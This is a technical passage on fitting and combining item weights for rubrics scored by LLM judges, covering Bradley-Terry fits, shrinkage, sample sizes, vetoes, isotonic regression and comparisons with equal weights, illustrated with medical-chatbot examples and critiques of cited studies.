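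Squaring each shortfall solves part of the problem. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) do this in *EcomWriteBench*, the writing benchmark with 37 shared abilities. In the example, the squared loss gives each item a weight of $2p-1$, so the four weights are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. The order is the same as with Bradley-Terry, but diagnosis now counts four times as much as source instead of 5.4 times. The Bradley-Terry fit is easier to interpret, so it is preferable unless there is a specific reason to want a margin.

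### Fixing the signs

An expert may be unsure how much a cited source matters but certain that it isn't a fault. The developer can use this knowledge by constraining the weights to be zero or more for merits and zero or less for faults. If judges prefer answers with a source 60% of the time, about 6% of samples of 50 pairs will still give the item a negative weight. The constraint sets the weight to zero in those samples. It also rules out weights such as 7 and −1 for two overlapping items that both describe merits.

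Gaebler and colleagues fitted their weights with and without constraints. The constrained version left only two items free, those for liberal and conservative argument, because neither is a merit or a fault in itself. On prompts that tested the balance between helpfulness and harm, the constrained scores agreed with other reward models nearly as closely as the unconstrained scores did. They point out that agreement isn't always desirable, because those models can share the faults of the preferences they were trained on.

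Constraining the signs of the weights can also hide a problem. If the unconstrained fit gives a merit a clearly negative weight, the LLM judge may be misreading the item, or the people who supplied the labels may dislike something that the experts value. The constrained fit would show only a weight of zero, so it makes sense to run both fits and investigate any item whose sign differs between them. Zero isn't necessarily the right weight either. If the item is about citing sources, for example, a model trained on the resulting reward gains nothing by citing them.

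### Shrinkage towards a default

Sign constraints do nothing about a weight that has the right sign but the wrong size. Shrinkage does, by adding a penalty for moving away from a default weight $m_k$:

$$\min_{w} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \,\big[v_k(A_i) - v_k(B_i)\big]\Big) + \frac{1}{2\tau^2} \sum_k (w_k - m_k)^2$$

In Bayesian terms, the developer starts with the belief that each true weight lies near $m_k$, with a standard deviation of $\tau$. A small $\tau$ expresses more trust in the default. When each pair differs on one item, the result is close to a weighted average of the fitted weight and the default:

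$$\hat{w}_k \approx \frac{n p (1-p) \, w_k^{\text{fit}} + m_k/\tau^2}{n p (1-p) + 1/\tau^2}$$

For the source item, $np(1-p)$ is 50 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12. If $\tau$ is 0.5, $1/\tau^2$ is 4, so the labels count three times as much as the default and the weight moves from 0.41 to 0.49. The table shows all four items, with the defaults scaled to the same total as the fitted weights.

| Item | Fitted weight | Expert default | Shrunk towards expert | Shrunk towards equal (1.21) |
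|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 2.20 | 1.86 | 2.04 | 1.77 |
| Emergency warning | 1.39 | 1.86 | 1.55 | 1.33 |
| Cites a source | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Kind tone | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Shrinking towards the expert points cuts the gap between tone and source from 0.44 to 0.23, but tone stays ahead.

Standard software usually shrinks weights towards zero, a method called ridge regression. Zero is a strange default for a rubric, because it implies that the items don't matter. In *Robust priors for regularized regression*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020) compared shrinkage towards different defaults on 20 datasets from research on decision-making. The task was to predict which of two options was better from features coded −1, 0 or 1, much like differences on yes-or-no rubric items, and each fit used only 50 pairs. Shrinkage towards equal weights predicted well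 however strong it was, while shrinkage towards zero did worse when it was strong. Shrinkage towards a deliberately poor default, a set of regression weights shuffled among the features, wasn't robust either.

de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019), in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, found a smaller advantage when they predicted depressive symptoms from a questionnaire with nine scales. The squared error was 88.45 with shrinkage towards equal weights and 92.16 with shrinkage towards zero, a reduction of 4%. This is a single dataset, and they used a different penalty (the lasso, which sets some deviations to exactly zero).

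Nobody has shown that expert points are generally a better default than equal weights. Aich and colleagues found a weak relation between expert weights and a simulated panel's votes, which is a reason not to assume that they are. A developer can try both defaults and keep the one that predicts new labels better. If items overlap, shrinking one item's weight toward its default also affects the weights of the items it overlaps with. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) describes the same technique for combining forecasts, where the result is a matrix-weighted average of the fitted weights and the defaults. In a rubric, pulling one item's weight up will therefore often push an overlapping item's weight down.

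### Choosing the amount of shrinkage

The right amount depends on how the error in the labels compares with the error in the default. de Rooij and colleagues present an analysis by Richard Darlington from 1978, which shrinks a single regression weight towards zero. It works the same way for any default. Let $b$ be the fitted weight, $\sigma_b^2$ its sampling variance and $\beta$ the true weight. If the developer keeps a share $s$ of the distance between the default and the fitted weight, the expected squared error is

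$$s^2 \sigma_b^2 + (1-s)^2 (\beta - m)^2$$

The term on the left is sampling error, which grows as $s$ rises, and the term on the right is the error from trusting the default. The sum is smallest at

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_b^2/(\beta-m)^2}$$

This is below 1 whenever the labels contain sampling error, so a little shrinkage is then better than none. The developer doesn't know $\beta$, but with many items can estimate the typical size of $\beta - m$, which $\tau$ stands for, by checking whether the fitted weights differ from the defaults by more than chance would produce. In the example, the average squared gap between the fitted and expert weights is 0.17, and sampling error alone would produce about 0.10. The remainder suggests a $\tau$ of roughly 0.3, not 0.5. With that value, source gets 0.57 and tone 0.61, but source moves back ahead if $\tau$ is below about 0.27. Four items are far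 too few for a reliable estimate, but because the order of the items can depend on $\tau$, the developer should settle how to choose it before looking at the order.

With more data, the usual way to choose $\tau$ is cross-validation. The developer splits the labels into five groups, fits the weights on four of them with each candidate $\tau$, measures the log loss on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test set. All pairs from the same prompt must go into the same group, or the test will be too easy. Log loss is a better guide here than the share of correct predictions, which changes only when a predicted winner does.

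### Sharing weights across tasks

A developer with several related tasks can use the labels from all of them to set the default weights for each one. Suppose the medical rubric scores advice on chest pain, rashes and back pain, but only 20 labels concern rashes. Weights fitted to those 20 labels alone would be mostly noise, while a single set for all three tasks couldn't give an emergency warning more weight for chest pain, where it probably matters more. The developer can instead fit common weights to all the labels, then fit each task's own weights with a penalty for moving away from the common ones.

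EcomWriteBench does this at three levels: all tasks, categories, and single tasks. Liang and colleagues tested how the benefit depends on the number of labels by discarding most of their training data. The table shows agreement on held-out data.

| Pairs per task | One set of weights for all tasks | Each task fitted alone | Each task fitted with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 83.5% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
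| 21 | 84.5% | 80.4% | 85.4% |
| 52 | 85.1% | 84.0% | 86.6% |
| 105 | 85.1% | 86.0% | 87.3% |

With 11 pairs per task, sharing improved on separate fits by 5.6 percentage points, but one common set of weights would have achieved most of that gain. With 105 pairs, separate fits did better than the common set, and sharing improved on them by 1.3 points. With all the labels, that improvement fell to 0.4 points. The test slightly favours sharing, because they chose its strength using agreement on validation data, while the other two methods had no such setting. Even with 11 pairs per task, sharing used roughly 760 pairs in total, because there were 69 tasks. A developer with 11 pairs and no related tasks could not benefit from it.

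### How many labels a rubric needs

Only pairs that differ on an item help to estimate its weight, and those with a hard-to-predict result help most. Suppose item $k$ differs in a share $q_k$ of the pairs, and let $h$ be the average of $p(1-p)$ in those pairs, which is at most 0.25. The sampling variance of the weight is then approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat{w}_k) \approx \frac{1}{n \, q_k \, h \, (1 - R_k^2)}$$

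where $R_k^2$ is the share of the variation in item $k$ that the other items explain. To get a 95% interval of plus or minus $e$, the developer sets $e$ equal to 1.96 standard errors and solves for the number of labels:

$$n \approx \frac{3.84}{e^2 \, q_k \, h \, (1 - R_k^2)}$$

Because of the square, halving the interval's width takes four times as many labels. An item that differs in 3% of pairs needs ten times as many labels as one that differs in 30%.

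Overlap enters through $R_k^2$. If the score differences on every two of the $K$ items have the same correlation $r$, then

$$\frac{1}{1-R_k^2} = \frac{1 + (K-2)r}{(1-r)\,(1+(K-1)r)}$$

which approaches $1/(1-r)$ as items multiply. The table gives the labels needed for an interval of plus or minus 0.4, assuming that each item differs in 30% of pairs and $h$ is 0.2.

| Items | No correlation | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
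|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 790 | 3,030 |
| 10 | 400 | 910 | 3,610 |
| 20 | 400 | 950 | 3,800 |

Adding items makes each weight in the table only slightly harder to estimate, because each label gives information on every item that differs. But the errors in the individual weights add up when the rubric is used to predict preferences. In large samples, estimating $K$ weights from $n$ labels raises the expected log loss on a new pair by about $K/2n$, so a rubric with ten times as many items needs ten times as many labels to predict equally well. This increase in loss doesn't depend on how much the items overlap, because errors in the weights of overlapping items largely cancel as long as the items keep occurring together.

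A large dataset can still contain few pairs that help estimate a particular weight. Liang and colleagues had 18,780 pairs with unanimous annotations, divided among 69 tasks. For each item in each task, they counted the pairs whose scores differed by more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The median count was 65, but a tenth of the item-task combinations had two or fewer and 7.6% had none, so shrinkage effectively set those weights. Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts per category were enough to estimate roughly 20 weights, but their comparisons were synthetic and followed fixed rules.

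### Whether the labels are worth their cost

Developers adopt rubrics partly to save experts' time, but fitting the weights uses up some of that time. If a doctor needs three minutes to compare two answers, the 200 labels in the example take 10 hours and the 950 in the table take about 48. The same doctor could assign points to four items in a few minutes. Even testing only whether tone outweighs source takes many comparisons. If the true win rates are 70% and 60%, the developer needs about 360 pairs for each item to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take a doctor 36 hours in total.

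This expense makes sense only if the rubric will score many more answers than the experts label. A hospital that wants to compare two chatbots once, on 300 questions, can ask its doctors which answer is better each time and skip the rubric. If it wants to check thousands of answers every week, paying for 48 hours of labelling is a small part of the total cost, though it will have to repeat some of the work when the LLM judge or the chatbot changes. Collecting preferences from a language model, as Gaebler and colleagues did, removes most of the cost, but the weights then describe the language model's preferences.

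Choosing pairs carefully reduces the number of labels needed. A pair in which one answer meets all four items and the other meets none is nearly useless, since the model already predicts that the better answer will win 99% of the time. Its $p(1-p)$ is about 0.008, compared with 0.25 for an even contest. The best pairs are close contests between answers that meet different items. To compare tone and source, the developer can pair an answer that has only a kind tone with one that has only a source. The fitted weights predict that tone wins 61% of these contests, and about 165 labels give an 80% chance of showing that the true figure isn't 50%, compared with 720 labels when each item has its own pairs.

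Software can also pick the pairs as labelling proceeds. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) tested several rules for doing this in simulations of ranking pieces of work. At low and moderate noise, a rule based on entropy, which favours comparisons whose results are uncertain, gave the most accurate rankings. At the highest noise level, a rule that aimed to separate the estimated strengths did better. The entropy rule needs a change before it can be used for weights, because two answers that meet exactly the same items have a perfectly uncertain result, but a label on them gives no information about any weight. The rule should instead favour pairs whose result depends on weights that are still uncertain.

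Pairs chosen in this way are unusual by design, so they are a poor test of how well the finished rubric predicts ordinary preferences. Jayasinghe and colleagues also cite Tom Bramley's warning that adaptive selection inflates the reliability scores of such rankings. The developer should therefore set aside some randomly chosen pairs for testing.

Some labels should also go to pairs that differ on several items, even though pairs that differ on one are easier to interpret. For example, one answer might have only the correct diagnosis, while another has the warning, the source and the kind tone but the wrong diagnosis. The fitted weights predict that doctors will prefer the second answer 61% of the time. If doctors almost always choose the first, more labels on pairs that differ on one item won't fix the prediction, because the error comes from assuming that the items' weights add up.

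## Combining items by something other than a weighted sum

In a weighted sum, each item has the same effect on the total regardless of what else the answer contains. A kind tone adds as many points to an answer that would poison the reader as to one that would help. Experts don't always judge this way. Some errors make the rest of an answer worthless, a tenth source adds less than the first, and a list of warning signs may be useless unless the answer also tells the reader how to respond to them.

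### Penalties, caps and vetoes

Suppose a medical rubric has 12 minor merits worth 1 point each and deducts 5 points for recommending a dangerous dose. The table shows four answers' scores under this rule and three alternatives: a 13-point deduction, a cap of 4 points on any answer that recommends a dangerous dose, and a veto that gives such an answer 0.

| Answer | Deduct 5 | Deduct 13 | Cap at 4 | Veto |
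|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 merits, dangerous dose | 7 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 merits, safe dose | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 merits, dangerous dose | −2 | −10 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 merits, safe dose | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the original deduction, a dangerous answer ranks first because its 12 merits outweigh the error. Deducting 13 points corrects the order, so a weighted sum can put every dangerous answer below every safe one. But this works only while the penalty exceeds all the merits combined, and anyone who adds items to the rubric has to raise it. A large penalty also increases the effect of the LLM judge's uncertainty. If the item score is a probability and the judge assigns a 10% chance that a safe answer contains a dangerous dose, the answer loses 1.3 points, more than any single merit is worth.

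The cap keeps the polished dangerous answer below the good safe one, but it doesn't change the scores of dangerous answers that would have scored less than 4 anyway, so the third answer beats the fourth. A cap therefore suits faults that should only keep an answer from getting a top mark. The veto puts both dangerous answers last but gives them the same score. That is harmless when choosing an answer to send, but if all of a model's attempts in training contained the error, they would all score the same and the model would have nothing to learn from.

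A veto's usefulness also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. Suppose 2% of answers recommend a dangerous dose, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the safe answers. Nearly three quarters of the vetoed answers would be safe. If a second, equally accurate judge with independent errors had to confirm each flag, that share would fall to 13%, but the pair would miss 19% of the dangerous answers instead of 10%.

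Fitting the penalty to preference labels doesn't guarantee that it will be large enough to outweigh an answer's merits. Suppose experts see 50 pairs that differ only in the dose and prefer the safe answer in 49. The Bradley-Terry penalty is $\ln 49$, or 3.89. If each merit wins 60% of its own pairs, its weight is 0.41, and 12 of them add up to 4.87. The fitted sum then predicts that, 73% of the time, experts would choose a dangerous answer with all 12 merits over a safe answer with none. Few doctors would make that choice, but no label contradicts the prediction, because none of the pairs compares a dangerous answer that has a dozen merits with a safe one that lacks them.

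A developer can let the labels choose between a penalty and a veto by adding one more unknown. If $M$ is the total for merits and $f$ is 1 when the answer contains the error and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$s = (1 - \gamma f)\,M - p f$$

An ordinary penalty has $\gamma = 0$, while a veto has $\gamma = 1$ and $p = 0$. When both answers in a pair contain the error, $p$ cancels and their scores differ by $(1-\gamma)(M_A - M_B)$. If experts choose between two answers with the error as consistently as between two without it, $\gamma$ is near 0, and if they choose at random, it is near 1. But if 1% of answers contain the error, both answers contain it in only about one random pair in 10,000, so the developer would have to write such pairs on purpose. For a rare error, it is simpler to ask the experts whether anything could make up for it.

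Average accuracy won't reveal a missing veto either. If 1% of answers contain the error, about 2% of pairs include such an answer, so a rule that gets every such pair wrong loses only about two percentage points of held-out agreement.

### Diminishing returns and combinations

An additive model handles diminishing returns by replacing each weight with a curve:

$$s(y) = \sum_k g_k\big(v_k(y)\big)$$

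In hotel reviews from Tripadvisor, Kitch and Shah found that the curves generally flatten. With the other ratings held at three stars, a guest's overall rating rose most when the service rating went from one star to two, and hardly at all when it went from four to five. A developer can get a similar effect from a weighted sum by splitting a graded item into steps, such as "cites at least one source" and "cites at least three", each with its own weight. For an item that the judge marks only yes or no, the curve has two points, so an additive model of a yes-or-no rubric is a weighted sum.

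Curves don't help with items that matter only together. Suppose experts rate an answer 1 if it both lists the warning signs and tells the reader to call an ambulance, and 0 otherwise. Of 320 answers, 100 do both, 100 only list the signs, 20 only say to call an ambulance, and 100 do neither. Least squares gives the signs a weight of 0.25 and the ambulance 0.75, although the experts treat the two items identically, because more of the failing answers have only the signs than only the ambulance. An answer that only says to call an ambulance gets a predicted rating of 0.63, but its true rating is 0. Kitch and Shah prove that uneven data can reverse the order of two weights when the experts' rule isn't a sum.

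Adding one column, the product of the two item scores, would make this fit exact. But 20 items form 190 pairs, and estimating a weight for every product would take far more labels than most developers have. It makes more sense to ask the experts which combinations they have in mind and add only those.

### An additive model and a neural network compared

A neural network can learn combinations of items without anyone specifying them. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps. They had ten LLM judges score 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers. Each judge scored one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. The target was a simulated preference. A language model played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and each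 answer was rated by one character chosen at random. The table gives R squared, with a fifth of the examples held out for testing.

| Rule | R squared |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Average of the ten judges, fixed scale | 0.498 |
| Average of the ten judges, fitted scale | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

Sprejer and colleagues report an improvement of about 15% over simple averaging, but more than half of it comes from fitting a scale to the average, which doesn't change the ranking of the answers. The remaining gain of about 0.03 combines the effects of unequal weights and curves. They didn't test ten fitted weights without curves, so the curves may have contributed nothing. The network's lead of 0.003 over the additive model, on 400 test examples, is too small to be evidence that combinations mattered.

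The choice of target had a much larger effect. When the target was the average rating of all 14 characters, the additive model reached an R squared of 0.695 and the network 0.690. With a separate model for each character, R squared ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. A developer with money for only one improvement would do better to collect several ratings of each answer than to replace the sum with a network.

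We can't tell from simulated labels whether people combine qualities non-additively. Language models supplied both the item scores and the target here, so any bias they share, such as favoring long answers, raises R squared without making the rule better at predicting human preferences. If the characters never treated a harmful passage as disqualifying, no rule fitted to their ratings could learn a veto.

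The additive model is still fairly easy to inspect, because a developer can plot one curve per judge. It needs more data than a weighted sum. If each curve has five free points, it needs roughly five times as many labels, because each curve adds as much error to predictions as five weights.

Sprejer and colleagues' importance ranking is less informative than the curves. It orders the judges by 1 minus the p-value of their curves, which reflects how strong the evidence is that a judge has some effect, not how large the effect is. Harmlessness ranked near the bottom, possibly only because few of the answers were harmful.

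### Isotonic regression

Kitch and Shah assume only that a better score on one item never lowers the total if the other scores stay the same, so they don't have to choose between curves and products. A rule with this property is called isotonic, and it can be written as a table with one value for every combination of item scores. At ICLR, where reviewers score three criteria from 1 to 4, the table has 64 entries.

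Isotonic regression fits the entries by starting from the average rating for each combination and correcting any pair in the wrong order. Suppose papers with scores of 2, 2 and 2 have an average overall rating of 4.2, while an equal number with 3, 2 and 2 average 3.8. If we ignore all other combinations, the fit gives both 4.0.

With little data, the table would mostly reproduce noise, so Kitch and Shah pull it towards a weighted sum:

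$$\min_{f,\,g} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(v_i) - r_i\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\big(f(v) - g(v)\big)^2$$

Here $v_i$ holds the item scores of answer $i$, $r_i$ is its rating, $f$ is the isotonic rule, $g$ is a constant plus a weighted sum with no negative weights, and $V$ is the set of combinations in the data. This method shrinks $f$ toward $g$. When $\lambda$ is 0, $g$ has no influence on $f$, and when $\lambda$ is infinite, $f$ becomes $g$.

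The algorithm rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1 and fits the rule to three quarters of the data with each of 20 values of $\lambda$. It clips predictions to this range and fills in values for combinations that never occurred. For example, if lower combinations reach at most 0.4 and higher ones start at 0.7, a missing combination gets 0.55, halfway between them. When $\lambda$ is infinite, the algorithm uses the weighted sum to fill the gaps instead. It then keeps the $\lambda$ with the smallest squared error on the remaining quarter and refits the rule to all the data.

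#### What the guarantees promise

Kitch and Shah prove two guarantees, both for the version before the final refit. If the true rule is a weighted sum, the method's worst-case error is at most a fixed multiple of that of ordinary regression with non-negative weights. The multiple grows with the logarithm of the number of $\lambda$ values, but the theorem doesn't give its size. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 ratings, the two methods did about equally well when the true rule was a sum.

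The other guarantee covers every isotonic rule. As long as each combination has some chance of occurring, the error falls to zero as data accumulate, roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ for $d$ items. Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as much data with three items, 64 times with six and about 1,000 times with ten. A rubric of 20 yes-or-no items has over a million combinations, so a developer with a few thousand labels would see almost none of them and would have to rely mainly on the weighted sum.

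Their theoretical case against simpler models is weaker than it sounds. They prove that additive models, even with product terms, cannot fit some isotonic rules, and that the error is "as bad as randomly guessing outputs up to a constant factor". In the proof, that constant is at most about 0.0002, on a scale where the largest possible squared error is 1. This is a typical error of about 1.5% of the rating scale. The real error could be much larger, but showing that requires data.

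#### Results on real ratings

The simulations show how much the isotonic method can improve on a weighted sum when the true total is far from one. In one simulation, the total was the lower of two weighted item scores, so a high score on one item couldn't compensate for a low score on the other. The weighted sum's error was 1.2 times the isotonic method's with 50 ratings and over 13 times with 1,000. The gains were smaller on real ratings.

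| Data | Ratings | Items | Reduction in squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews (four sets) | 197,031 to 371,185 | 6 | 8.0% to 11.6% |
| ICLR reviews, 2023 to 2025 | 13,212 to 46,748 | 3 | 1.8% to 4.5% |
| Robot designs for NASA | 3,850 | 2 | 0.0% |

Only the hotel results are statistically significant. Much of the prediction error comes from disagreement between raters, which no rule based on the item scores can remove. After subtracting an estimate of this disagreement, Kitch and Shah found that the isotonic method cut the remaining error on hotel reviews by 54% to 69%. They suggest that ordinary regression may be enough for predicting noisy ratings, and that the isotonic method's extra flexibility is more useful for learning how raters combine the items. A monotone neural network, which also assumes that raising an item score never lowers the overall rating, did nearly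 as well on the hotel data.

They found stronger evidence against a weighted sum in 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026. A $\lambda$ of 0 did best in validation, and the exact weighted sum gave the worst predictions of all the settings. Raising one criterion by a point added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, but about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4.

Even so, a weighted sum might rank these papers well. Suppose reviewers add the three scores and then stretch the top of the scale, so that each further point counts for more. An improvement would then be worth more on a strong paper, but the ranking would stay the same. Kitch and Shah compared their method with plain sums, neural networks and boosted trees, but not with a stretched sum, so their results don't show whether the criteria interact.

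The fitted rule has no weights, so Kitch and Shah plot the effect of one criterion with the others fixed. They also calculate how much each criterion improves predictions, averaged over every possible order of adding the criteria. By this measure, the contribution criterion accounts for 47% of the predictive power. With three criteria, a developer could also print all 64 of the rule's entries on one page, which is arguably as easy to check as a set of weights, but with ten criteria there would be over a million entries.

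### A network that learns each judge's preferences

People can also differ in how they combine the same items. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), a method first published in 2024, uses a network to predict how satisfied a particular person would be with a chatbot conversation about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. GPT-3.5 answered nine multiple-choice questions about each conversation, eight on qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and one on overall satisfaction.

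The network receives the probability that GPT-3.5 gives to every possible answer, not just the likeliest. A model that is sure of a 3 and one that is torn between 2 and 4 have the same average, but the people rating those conversations may not agree to the same extent. If $x$ contains all these probabilities, the network computes

$$z_1 = \sigma\big((W_1 + W_1^a)\,x\big), \quad z_2 = \sigma\big((W_2 + W_2^a)\,z_1\big), \quad \hat{p}_a = \text{softmax}\big((V + V^a)\,z_2\big)$$

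where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, each layer also has a constant, and the softmax turns the results into probabilities for each rating. All the human judges share $W_1$, $W_2$ and $V$, while the matrices marked $a$ belong to judge $a$. They allow one judge to be harsher than the others, or to care more about citations. Training starts with the judges' answers to all nine questions and ends with satisfaction alone.

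Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 24 judges' evaluations of artificial conversations, 741 in total and about 31 per judge. They tested it on 223 real conversations that 13 of the same judges had held and rated from 1 to 4. The error in the table is the root mean squared error.

| Prediction of satisfaction | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating for every conversation | 0.82 | n/a |
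| GPT-3.5's own rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5's own rating, adjusted for each judge | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network with all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Same network without judge parameters | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Network that also sees the judge's other eight answers | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The network's error is less than half that of GPT-3.5's own rating, but this is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.35. An error of 0.42, compared with 0.82 for a constant, means that the network explains about three quarters of the variance, as Hashemi and colleagues also calculate. The correlation across the same predictions should then be about 0.85 or more. Computing the correlation separately for each judge might account for the gap, but the paper describes ranking all the combinations of conversation and judge together. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, it is safer not to rely on the claim that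 the error was halved.

The results also don't show that a network was necessary, because Hashemi and colleagues didn't compare it with a weighted sum of the nine scores, with or without a separate constant for each judge. Removing the judge parameters worsened the results more than removing either stage of training, but some of what those parameters capture is probably leniency, which doesn't affect which of two answers a judge prefers. A developer scoring new answers would have to average the predictions for a group of trusted judges, as Hashemi and colleagues suggest.

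Better item scores would probably help more than a better way of combining them. When the network was also given the judge's own answers to the other eight questions, the correlation doubled to 0.72.

The method needs little data for its size. Performance was reasonable with a fifth of the training set, about 150 evaluations, and had nearly levelled off at four fifths. But each evaluation includes up to nine human answers, and skipping the training on all nine questions lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.23.

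A developer can find out which questions help the network predict ratings by removing a question and training again. Without the question about whether claims have citations, the correlation fell to 0.08, while removing the one about redundancy made almost no difference. This method doesn't show how many points a better answer earns, and nothing in the network ensures that a better answer raises the predicted rating at all.

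### What a reader can still inspect

The main argument against flexible rules is that they are harder to understand and check than a weighted sum. A doctor who reads that emergency advice is worth 5 points and plain language 2 can disagree and propose other numbers, but can't do the same for an entry in $W_2$. With a weighted sum, a developer whose chatbot scores badly can also see from the weights which item to improve first, and someone who disputes a score can recalculate it by hand.

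Some of this transparency remains whatever the new rule is, because the item scores stay visible. A reviewer can still see that the judge marked a dose as dangerous and check whether it was. Only the step from the item scores to the total becomes harder to follow, which matters little on an internal dashboard but a lot when the total decides a student's mark.

Fitted weights are also harder to interpret than they look. In the ambulance example, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 describe a rule that treats two items alike, so a doctor who tried to correct them would be arguing about an incidental feature of the data. Some rules that aren't weighted sums are easier to understand. For example, "An answer with a dangerous dose scores 0" is clearer than a penalty of 13, and an expert can approve or reject it without seeing the other items.

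There is little evidence so far for giving up the sum entirely. The clearest gains on human ratings came from a dataset of hundreds of thousands of hotel reviews with graded items, and few rubrics have nearly that much data. A sum can also approximate other rules well, as it did in Yntema and Torgerson's experiment with shapes.

Flexible methods are still useful for finding what a sum misses. A developer can fit a sum and either an isotonic rule or a network to the same labels, then show experts the held-out answers on which the two disagree most. For example, the network may repeatedly give lower scores than the sum to answers that list warning signs without saying what to do. If the experts agree with the lower scores, the developer can add the product of those two items to the sum and discard the network.

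## Testing fitted weights against equal and expert weights

A developer who has fitted weights still has to check whether they predict better than weights that need no labels, such as the experts' points or equal weights. Equal weights are hard to beat, because changing a rubric's weights often changes its scores very little.

### Why different weights give similar scores

Take a rubric with $K$ items and rescale the item scores so that each has a variance of 1. Suppose every two items have the same correlation $r$, and the weights are all positive, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $c$. (Fixing the mean loses nothing, because multiplying all the weights by one number leaves the ranking unchanged.) Let $E$ be the total with equal weights and $W$ the total with the unequal ones. Adding up the items' variances and covariances gives

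$$\text{Var}(E) = \text{Cov}(E,W) = K(1 - r + Kr), \qquad \text{Var}(W) = K\big[(1-r)(1+c^2) + Kr\big]$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the totals:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1 - r + Kr}{(1-r)(1+c^2) + Kr}}$$

In the chest-pain rubric, the weights of 5, 3, 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of 0.54 times their mean, so a $c$ of 0.5 is realistic. With ten items, $\rho$ is then 0.89 if the items are uncorrelated and 0.98 if $r$ is 0.3. The spread of the weights affects only the term $(1-r)(1+c^2)$, not the term $Kr$, which comes from what the items have in common.

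A developer will care more about how often two sets of weights pick different answers. If score differences are roughly normally distributed, the two sets disagree on a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of pairs. The table gives both figures for ten items.

| Correlation between items | $\rho$, $c = 0.5$ | Pairs ordered differently | $\rho$, $c = 1$ | Pairs ordered differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 15% | 0.71 | 25% |
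| 0.1 | 0.95 | 11% | 0.82 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 7% | 0.92 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 4% | 0.97 | 8% |

These shares limit how much fitting can help. If two rules disagree on 7% of pairs, switching from one to the other can raise agreement with the judges by at most 7 percentage points, and only if the judges side with the new rule on every disputed pair. If they side with it on 60% of those pairs, the gain is 1.4 points.

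Adding positively correlated items makes the weights matter even less. With 30 items, an $r$ of 0.3 and a $c$ of 0.5, $\rho$ is 0.99. Samuel Wilks proved a general version of this in 1938. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) summarises his result as saying that almost any weights give the same prediction once there are enough correlated predictors pointing in the right direction. If the items are uncorrelated, however, $\rho$ stays at $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$ regardless of the number of items.

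The formula assumes standardised scores, but most rubrics don't use them. A yes-or-no item that half the answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that 99% meet has a standard deviation of 0.1. If both items are worth 1 point, the second therefore has a fifth as much influence on the ranking as the first.

### Tests on older prediction problems

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this on real data in *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974). They compared equal weights, regression weights applied to new cases, and weights with random sizes but the right signs. The table shows how well the predictions from each kind of weights correlated with the actual values in three of their datasets.

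| Prediction | Random sizes | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from 11 test scales | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades of graduate students in Illinois, from 10 measures | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon, from 3 measures | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Equal weights did better than regression for both groups of students and clearly worse for the psychiatric patients. Sample size probably explains much of this. Goldberg's study had 861 patients, whereas the Oregon regression took its weights from half of 111 students, according to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. That is about 18 students per weight. In the same article, Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor before it outperforms equal weights, so the two should have performed about equally in Oregon. With so few students,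 some of the .10 gap may be luck.

Unequal weights weren't essential even for the patients. Goldberg's formula, which weights five scales equally, reached .44, so choosing the right scales and signs did almost as well as regression on all 11 scales.

Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant facts but bad at combining them. One of his examples is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

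Einhorn and Robin Hogarth analysed equal weights mathematically in 1975. In Wainer's summary of their results, equal weights aren't sensitive to outliers, often predict new cases better than regression weights, and almost never do drastically worse.

Wainer went further and argued that equal weights lose little even when someone knows the true ones. He took $k$ uncorrelated predictors whose true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaced each weight with 0.5. He put the expected loss at less than $k/96$ of the target's variance. But his proof sums the squared errors over the interval without dividing by its width of 0.5. The correct loss per predictor is twice as large:

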